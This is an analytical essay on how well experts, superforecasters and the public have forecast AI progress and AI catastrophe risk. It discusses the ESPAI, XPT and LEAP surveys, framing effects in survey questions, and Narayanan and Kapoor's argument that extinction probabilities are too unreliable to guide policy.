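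The median expert still saw a 40% chance that the question for 2040 would resolve as "No". The rules can't explain this, because that deadline left plenty of time for a solution to be recognised. Sceptical panellists wrote that the problems needed deep new concepts, whereas language models recombined patterns they had already learned. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. More optimistic panellists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and that the world would see the result within 12 to 18 months. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution 20 months later. Hassabis had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, but the panellists who dismissed such statements for that reason made less accurate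 forecasts.

### How forecasts have moved

If forecasters find that they have been expecting too little, their dates should move earlier, as they did in ESPAI. The combined forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. A change in wording does not explain the 13-year jump between the last two surveys, because even the half of the 2023 respondents whose version of the question tends to produce later dates predicted a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast. The 2023 survey also drew on more conferences and journals, but this had no notable effect on the answers.

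Forecasts for particular tasks changed far less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and they may have impressed respondents so much that they moved the distant goal 13 years earlier without much changing their forecasts for the steps towards it. The size of that revision doesn't show whether respondents were correcting an old mistake or overreacting to striking news.

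LEAP can better detect learning because it surveys the same people repeatedly. In the survey's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from summer 2025 that asked panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25.

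These are small changes for nine months of rapid progress. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Of the rest, 15% moved up and 11% moved down. The superforecasters began lower than the experts and moved further, which is consistent with correcting an underestimate, but nobody will know until 2040 whether their new forecasts are more accurate.

Another forecast in the same wave already looks too low. Panellists predicted the longest tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's end-of-year forecast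 and less than half an hour below the other two.

The panel's longer-range forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If that took until the middle of 2030, each doubling would last about three years. The record had just doubled during a three-week survey. One impressive new model may have exaggerated the underlying pace, but a three-year doubling time still looks unlikely.

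The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey in which a panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had already solved three between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five, only about three more than the median expert expected for 2026.

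### Forecasts that were right or too optimistic

Some forecasters have not underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
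| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

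OpenAI's o3 model, announced around the same time, raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to almost 72%. Forecasters who knew about o3 were therefore predicting smaller jumps than the table suggests. Even so, the median benchmark forecasts were good. They were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for OSWorld and Cybench, and too high for SWE-bench.

Within the survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 made slightly better forecasts than the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant. Following AI closely may matter more for accuracy than expecting AGI soon. Even so, the survey's respondents, who were enthusiastic about AI as a group, underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half.

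An older tournament on Metaculus produced a similar split. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no evidence of bias across all the questions combined, but the forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and numbers of publications. The author doubts that some of the non-benchmark questions are very informative about AI, since one concerned supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

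XPT participants also made large errors in the opposite direction on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million, 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

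The XPT's forecasters underestimated AI progress but expected too much of carbon capture, so they did not underestimate technology in general. People's trouble with exponential growth may help explain the first error, but it can't explain the second. A simpler explanation is that the forecasters expected moderate progress everywhere because they couldn't tell which technologies would advance quickly. If so, their forecasts for the next technology could be wrong in either direction, and only specific knowledge of AI would justify moving their AI forecasts earlier.

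### Benchmark scores and useful work

Researchers tend to build benchmarks for skills that AI lacks but might soon acquire, and companies then work to raise the scores. Forecasting questions about benchmarks therefore tend to cover areas where fast progress is likely. A reader of Steinhardt's first report suggested using this pattern of fast progress as a base rate. Scores on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Forecasters who had collected such cases would have been less surprised by the progress on MATH, but would have learned little about skills without benchmarks.

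In January 2026, the author of *Hurtling through 2026* predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and by August thought that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Progress was uneven. Mathematics was well ahead, with several systems achieving perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad. AI had also arguably met the spirit of a prediction that it would write a paper good enough for a top journal, which the author had given only a 20% chance. But the author found no clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, which had been given an 80% chance, and organising a wedding was still far out of reach. The author concedes that the milestones were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

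RE-Bench is meant to track how well AI can do AI research, but it leaves out much of that work. Epoch AI points out that its tasks are tidy, with clear feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A high score therefore doesn't show that AI could take over the research. Forecasters predicted the 2025 score almost exactly, but they could still be badly wrong about when AI will automate AI research.

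Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers presumably pay for AI that is useful to them. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' combined annualized revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, while many forecasters expected it to double or triple. Customers may be paying partly for experiments that they will later abandon, but revenue is still a measure of real-world use, and even people who predict early AGI underestimated its growth in 2025.

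These misses give forecasters good reason to expect transformative AI sooner if their late dates rested on slow progress in mathematics or coding. Others, such as the researcher Ege Erdil, expect a long wait because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to the abilities that matter, and high scores do not count against that view. The XPT will provide a more direct test in 2030, when one of its questions will be resolved by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

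## The case that the wording of the question produces the number

Calling a forecast too early or too low assumes that the forecaster had a definite expectation before being asked. Survey experiments give some reason to doubt this. They have found framing effects, in which people give different answers when asked for the same quantity in a different form. These effects have moved AI forecasts by decades and, in one case, by a factor of more than half a million. On this view, many of the numbers in the debate depend partly on how the questions were asked.

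Researchers can detect a framing effect without knowing the right answer by randomly assigning respondents to two wordings of a question and comparing the results. Because assignment is random, the two groups should hold much the same beliefs, so a difference too large for chance must come from the wording. The comparison doesn't show which forecast is closer to the truth, but if one group's forecast is 17 years and the other's is 34, at least one is wrong by 8.5 years or more.

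### Asking for a year or for a probability

Those two figures come from ESPAI's 2023 question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues randomly split their respondents into two equal groups, and each person answered in the same format throughout. The fixed-probabilities group estimated how many years it would take until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The fixed-years group estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

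Someone with a settled forecast should answer both formats from the same probability curve. If the curve reaches 50% after 20 years, they should answer "20 years" when given the probability and "50%" when given the number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median raw answers.

| Fixed probability | Median wait | Fixed period | Median probability |
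|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

The first group gave a 50% chance within 20 years. The second group gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers, adjusting its shape and how far it stretches over time until it passed as close as possible to the three points. They then averaged the curves year by year. For example, if three people's curves gave 10%, 30% and 80% for 2040, the combined curve would give 40%. The combined curve reached 50% after 34 years for the fixed-years group and after 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group. With both groups together, it took 24 years, which gives the headline date of 2047.

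The raw medians differ by the same factor of two, so the curve-fitting did not create the gap. The fitting does distort some individual answers, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

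The format affects other questions too. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When respondents were instead asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or an earlier year. Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Nobody has established why the two question formats produce different forecasts. One possibility is anchoring, in which a number shown beforehand influences the answer. A respondent with only a hazy expectation may treat "10 years" as soon and give it a cautiously low probability. The same respondent, asked when the chance will reach 90%, has to give a number of years and may choose a round one that feels far enough away. The formats also differ for someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive. When the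 years are fixed, that person can enter low percentages, but when the probability is fixed, they have to write "never" or "infinity" in a box meant for a number of years. The team recorded such answers as 100 million years.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally. This is a reasonable compromise, but one format yields a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2040 and the other by about 2057, and both dates would be too late if HLMI arrived in 2030.

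Researchers could compare each format's forecasts for the survey's shorter-range tasks with the dates when AI masters them. The fixed-probabilities format would probably do better, because it produces earlier dates and AI has recently reached many milestones ahead of forecasts. A better score would not prove that the format measures beliefs more faithfully, since its earlier dates may just happen to offset the respondents' caution.

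### All tasks and all occupations

Changing "tasks" to "occupations" has a much larger effect. The HLMI question is about tasks. Another 774 people answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore adoption. Respondents gave HLMI even odds by 2047 and full automation even odds by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

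The order is also odd. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each forecast only one of the two events, just as each analyst in Istanbul saw only one version of the question about Poland. The task forecasts contain a smaller puzzle of the same kind, since respondents gave even odds that AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem by 2050, three years after they expected machines to be able to do every task.

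Adamczewski argues that the two questions are two framings of one question and pools the answers. He also takes the median of people's probabilities for each year instead of the mean.

| Chance that the milestone is feasible | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, using medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

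Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, rather than the published 2116. The choice between mean and median matters because opinions about occupations are polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gives answers close to 0% and another close to 100%. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, so a reader could reasonably use either.

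Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between tasks and occupations, but they suggest several explanations besides the choice of noun:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Respondents in the occupations group first made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates later.
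- People may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks.
- They may have forecast when employers would replace workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.
- They may simply not regard the two events as closely connected.

The disruption explanation can't account for the whole gap. The combined forecast puts the chance of automation by 2051 at 20% for occupations and slightly more than 50% for tasks. If the assumption about science were the only difference, respondents would have to believe there was a more than 60% chance that some disaster would delay automation beyond 2051. The list of hard cases is a more promising explanation, and the team could test it by asking half the respondents about full automation first.

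Part of the 2116 figure also comes from extrapolation. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years were asked about occupations only up to 50 years ahead, and their median probability for that date was 10%. For most of them, the date at which the probability reaches 50% therefore comes from a fitted curve. But extrapolation doesn't explain the gap between occupations and tasks, because respondents who named years directly gave a median of 70 years for occupations and 20 for tasks.

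Another question in the survey weakly supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. Extending that progress at a constant pace gives a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for tasks than to the 93 for occupations. The support is weak because one area reaching human level is a smaller achievement than machines mastering all human work.

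Publications that cite the 2023 survey rarely report the date for occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 of them and found that seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest effect came from the public survey that accompanied the XPT. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, describes the survey in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The Institute recruited several hundred people online and asked them for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answers were 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause, which fell between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'.

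The researchers then asked the same people again, this time showing them a list of about ten events and their probabilities. The list ran from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000.

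The second question changed the format and added a list of rare events, and the two wordings were not randomly assigned, so either change could have moved the answers. People usually see percentages in elections and weather reports, where values below 1% are rare, but they see "1 in X" in lotteries. The list may also have suggested that the researchers thought the first answers were too high. Separating these effects would take four randomly assigned groups, one for each combination of format (percentage or "1 in X") and list (present or absent).

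A follow-up partly isolates the effect of the list. When the Institute removed the rarest events, several participants chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger suggests that these people may be badly calibrated for rare events, or may be using the bottom of whatever scale they see to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, "1 in 30 million" expresses roughly the same opinion as "hardly any chance", and nobody should use it in a calculation.

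Percentages can mislead in the opposite direction. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction. Asked whether that meant a zero chance, she said it was more like 15%. A person who thinks only in whole percentages between 1 and 99 cannot express a chance of one in a million.

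Examples of rare events could make forecasts more accurate as well as lower. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning deaths, she changed her answer to about 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. This is only one guess, but researchers could test the method in the same way on other risks with known frequencies. Karger said that a project led by Pavel Atanasov was doing this, and that early results from a few hundred people favoured some ways of asking over others. Applying the results to extinction is harder because, unlike lightning deaths, it has no yearly record to check forecasts against.

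At the time of the interview, the Institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. Both groups may be less suggestible, since they work with probabilities more often and many of them already had a view. Grace and colleagues add that researchers who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. One might expect the opposite if practice with rare events lowered people's estimates. Neither point shows how much the format would change experts' answers. Experts could be a thousand times less sensitive to it than the public and still change their answers by a factor of 600.

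Smaller changes in wording made little difference to the answers of ESPAI's experts. Each respondent saw one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

| Wording | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

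Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second answer should not be higher than the first. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely, as in the conjunction fallacy. But the medians differ by only a factor of two. All three questions asked for an ordinary probability without any examples, so the results don't show that experts would resist the "1 in X" treatment.

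### Predicting what a panel will say

Respondents can also answer a different question from the one readers later see. In 2025, LEAP's panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as "best matching" what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, leaving about half for moderate. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these figures as probabilities, including a "23% chance" of rapid progress.

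A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panellist believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if progress is slower. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

Her answer is 13 points higher than her belief because she allows for the panel's mistakes. The gap grows to about 19 points if her answer is 23% and she has the same opinion of the panel. Her own probability of rapid progress is then only about 4%, since 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.20 is about 0.23.

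The share equals her belief if she expects everyone on the panel to judge correctly. "Rapid" will then get either all of the votes or none, and 23% is the average of those two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An average is the right answer here because the Institute scores these answers by squared error. If it used absolute error, the panellist in the first example should answer 20%, the share she considers most likely.

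An Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), compares the error to reading an election forecast's 55% vote share as a 55% chance of winning. It also points out that someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose "slow" would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of it.

A co-author of the LEAP report defended the question in a reply to the post, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true and that a vote gives the Institute a result it can use to reward accuracy. The co-author also cited the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of a group's combined judgment to be better than most of its members' judgments. These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't make the answers probabilities. The Institute accepted this after further argument from the blogger titotal.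 By 2 December 2025, it had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction makes the report accurate, but it doesn't show what the panellists meant by their answers. The question and scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder of the task at the end, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. Some answers are probably predictions about votes and others personal probabilities, and nobody knows the proportions. Asking for each person's own probability as well would have avoided the problem. This was one of 18 questions, so the mistake doesn't affect most of LEAP's findings.

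### A choice of three futures

The post's original complaint was that the scenarios did not include one in which progress stalled. In the slowest scenario, AI can plan and book a family's week-long holiday as well as a good travel agent and write a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. The author thought such an ambitious minimum would anchor respondents by making fast progress seem normal, and wanted the slowest option to be near-stagnation. As evidence that the minimum was too high, the author noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, well after the scenario's deadline.

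The LEAP author replied that "best matching" covers slower futures too, because anyone who expected AI to stall could choose the slow scenario as the closest match. The instructions also acknowledged that people might disagree with the descriptions. Some panellists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who also defended the survey, saw no sign of wording bias in the results. He added that several other LEAP questions let respondents predict very little progress, so a large bias in this one should produce a visible mismatch with the answers to those.

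A mismatch would be informative, but its absence would not rule out a bias that affected the whole survey. The critic is right that the answers to a single version can't settle the question. If the Institute gave half of the panel an extra scenario in which AI stalls, it could see whether the predicted share for "rapid" fell. Some drop would be expected anyway, because a fourth option takes share from the other three. But hardly anyone who would otherwise choose "rapid" should prefer "stalled", so a large drop would suggest anchoring. The LEAP author said the team was running framing tests within the survey and would publish the results.

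### A survey in which the format mattered less

If people have no real beliefs about remote events, wording should matter most for questions they have hardly considered. One such question is when AI will have subjective experience, that is, perceive or feel things from its own point of view. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about this for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). As in ESPAI, some respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates and others gave years for fixed probabilities.

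| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two formats in the dates at which the curves reached 50% (p = 0.88). The format that doubled the forecast time to HLMI in ESPAI had no detectable effect on these dates, even though few people can have had a considered view of the subject.

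The two formats gave less consistent answers for later dates. In one, the public's median probability for 2100 was 60%, while in the other, the median member of the public expected the chance to reach 90% by 2075. The second format had no "never" option, which Dreksler and colleagues think may have produced earlier and less reliable dates.

Answers to another of their questions suggest that this was a serious problem. The median member of the public saw a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that thinks the chance of it ever arriving is at most 75%, so no year they could give for a 90% chance would be correct. If the two format groups were alike, at least half of the public sample was in this position, yet the typical respondent still gave a year, so for those people the format produced the number.

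### No belief, or an imprecise one

Adamczewski notes that purists might describe expert opinion on these questions as "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. ESPAI gives that description some support, since only 7.6% of its respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, and 10.3% about its social effects. Most of the others, despite their expertise in AI, presumably worked out an answer while filling in the survey, using whatever the question brought to mind.

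But answers to an unchanged question also respond to events, so wording cannot be the only source of the numbers. The shift to earlier HLMI dates after ChatGPT's launch is statistically significant even when the comparison is limited to respondents who answered in the fixed-probabilities format (p = 0.0001). A survey format that biases forecasts towards later dates can still show that expectations have moved. Some changes in wording also have no effect. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents an extra example of AI safety research before asking how much priority society should give such research, and the two groups answered alike.

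The evidence fits better with researchers having real but imprecise beliefs about timing. A researcher might think HLMI is neither imminent nor centuries away, and be equally comfortable giving it even odds within 17 years or within 34. The question format then determines which part of that range they give as their answer. If so, a single date makes the researcher's belief look more precise than it is, and survey reports should include the result for each wording next to the combined figure. Comparisons over time, or between groups that saw the same wording, are more reliable than the dates themselves, though they can still mislead if one group is more sensitive to wording than the other.

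How much the imprecision matters depends on its size. A government preparing for HLMI could make a plan that works whether the forecast gives even odds by 2040 or by 2057. The gap between 2047 and 2116 is harder to plan for, although much of it may come from people imagining different events. The same members of the public gave both a 2% chance and a 1 in 30 million chance of extinction, a range too wide for most purposes. With about eight billion people alive, the first figure implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. A cost-benefit analysis would justify enormous spending in the first case and almost none in the second.

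## The case against giving probabilities of AI catastrophe

If changing the form of a question can change people's estimates of extinction risk by a factor of more than half a million, governments might do better to ignore those estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they should. They say a government has to justify restrictions on people's freedom to the people those restrictions harm. For example, a ban on openly releasing AI models would hurt firms that build on them, and a forecaster's hunch gives those firms no reason to accept the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics or companies making these forecasts, and they largely accept that a one-off event can have a probability.

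### Past cases, theory and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic to accept a probability only by counting past cases, deducing it from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. They argue that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

Car insurers can estimate risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they include. To estimate the risk of AI catastrophe, people have proposed counting animal extinctions, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it.

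Scientists can estimate the risk of human extinction from an asteroid without a past case because theory lets them extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, models that estimate when computers will match the brain rest on much weaker assumptions and don't address loss of control.

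That leaves judgment, and a forecaster's good record on one kind of question doesn't justify trusting their judgment on every other kind. Nobody would believe an unexplained forecast that aliens will land within a year just because the forecaster was good at calling elections. Narayanan and Kapoor think skill on ordinary questions is equally weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction by AI, and the XPT has so far found no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Some of the tournament's organisers had anticipated this difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which argues that forecasting tournaments suit the subject poorly because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

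Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The first reports every probability exactly. The second does the same, but reports anything below 1% as 1%, and so is wrong about only one event in a hundred, by at most one percentage point. If the two answer different questions, each must make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With the Brier score, which is based on squared error, each must make about a trillion.

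Such exaggeration could be detected if it were large, contrary to their conclusion. It has little effect on their comparison because the forecasters agree on 99% of the questions. Suppose someone instead gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chances are one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If the 1% figures were right, the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Such a test still wouldn't show whether the same person exaggerates the risk from AI, so the example of the aliens is the stronger objection.

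### Why the estimates might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are biased upward. AI research attracts people who expect a lot from AI, and someone who thinks it can change the world can reasonably fear that it will do so for the worse. Within the AI safety community, a high "p(doom)" (one's probability of an AI catastrophe) has become a way to show commitment. Forecasting also attracts people who already worry about such risks. A few elections would expose a shared bias toward incumbents among election forecasters, but there are no comparable outcomes to correct a shared bias about extinction.

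The scoring rules may add to the problem. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 1% to an event with a true chance of one in a million loses about 0.01 points on average, while one who gives one in a million to an event with a true chance of 1% loses about 0.08. A forecaster who answers zero loses infinitely many points if the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that forecasters who have only a range in mind should answer near the top of it.

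For example, a forecaster might think the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The best answer under the rule is the average, 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle value. This average is the overall probability implied by those beliefs and the right figure for weighing costs against benefits, so it isn't really an exaggeration. It misleads only readers who take it for the risk the forecaster considers typical.

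Small errors in these estimates matter because the stakes are large. With billions of lives at risk, even a 1% chance of catastrophe could seem to justify drastic measures such as halting AI development. If a government also counted everyone who might ever be born, even a tiny probability would outweigh all its other concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

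They acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they don't examine those reasons, because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Their list therefore shows only that the estimates could be too high.

### How far the estimates spread

In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. For a catastrophe that falls short of extinction, the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and the median AI expert gave 12%.

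These figures hide most of the disagreement. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted 163 individual XPT forecasts of extinction by AI to yearly risks. Converted back to totals for the whole period, the forecasts range from about 1 in 100 billion to 92%, excluding answers of exactly zero. Superforecasters' answers alone cover nearly all of that range. Even without the highest and lowest 5%, the forecasts range from about one in a million to 37%.

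On an ordinary chart from 0 to 100%, forecasts of 0.1%, one in a million and one in a billion all sit against the left edge. From the XPT's own chart, Narayanan and Kapoor could say only that the superforecasters' 25th percentile looked like zero. A logarithmic scale separates these forecasts by giving equal space to each factor of ten, but it can also make a disagreement look more important than it is. Few governments would act differently on a risk of one in a million than on one in a billion, yet the gap between them takes up as much room as the gap between 0.1% and 100%.

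Zero has no logarithm, so it can't appear on a logarithmic scale. Seven of the 163 forecasts were zero, six of them from superforecasters. Grilo excluded these answers because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, and supposed that the forecasters meant "astronomically low". An analyst could instead plot them at an arbitrary tiny value, such as one in a quadrillion. The choice hardly affects the median, because these answers rank lowest whatever tiny value they are given. But it greatly affects the geometric mean, which is calculated by multiplying all the answers together, so a single zero makes it zero. Even with the zeros removed, the ordinary mean of the yearly risks is 22 times the geometric mean.

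More recent figures come from LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports panellists' probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
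|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. The median XPT expert had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% without assuming rapid progress, but the two panels had different members, so the lower LEAP figures don't show that experts have become less worried.

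LEAP participants also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about this, although the XPT's superforecasters had put the chance of extinction at about an eighth of the experts' figure. This suggests that the two groups disagree less about whether AI will do serious harm than about whether that harm could grow until it kills everyone.

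### Eight weeks of argument

XPT participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side substantially changed the other's views. Some readers thought the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

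Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had given extinction by AI less than a 1% chance in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each tried to summarise the other's view.

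The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release, not because of anything the sceptics said.

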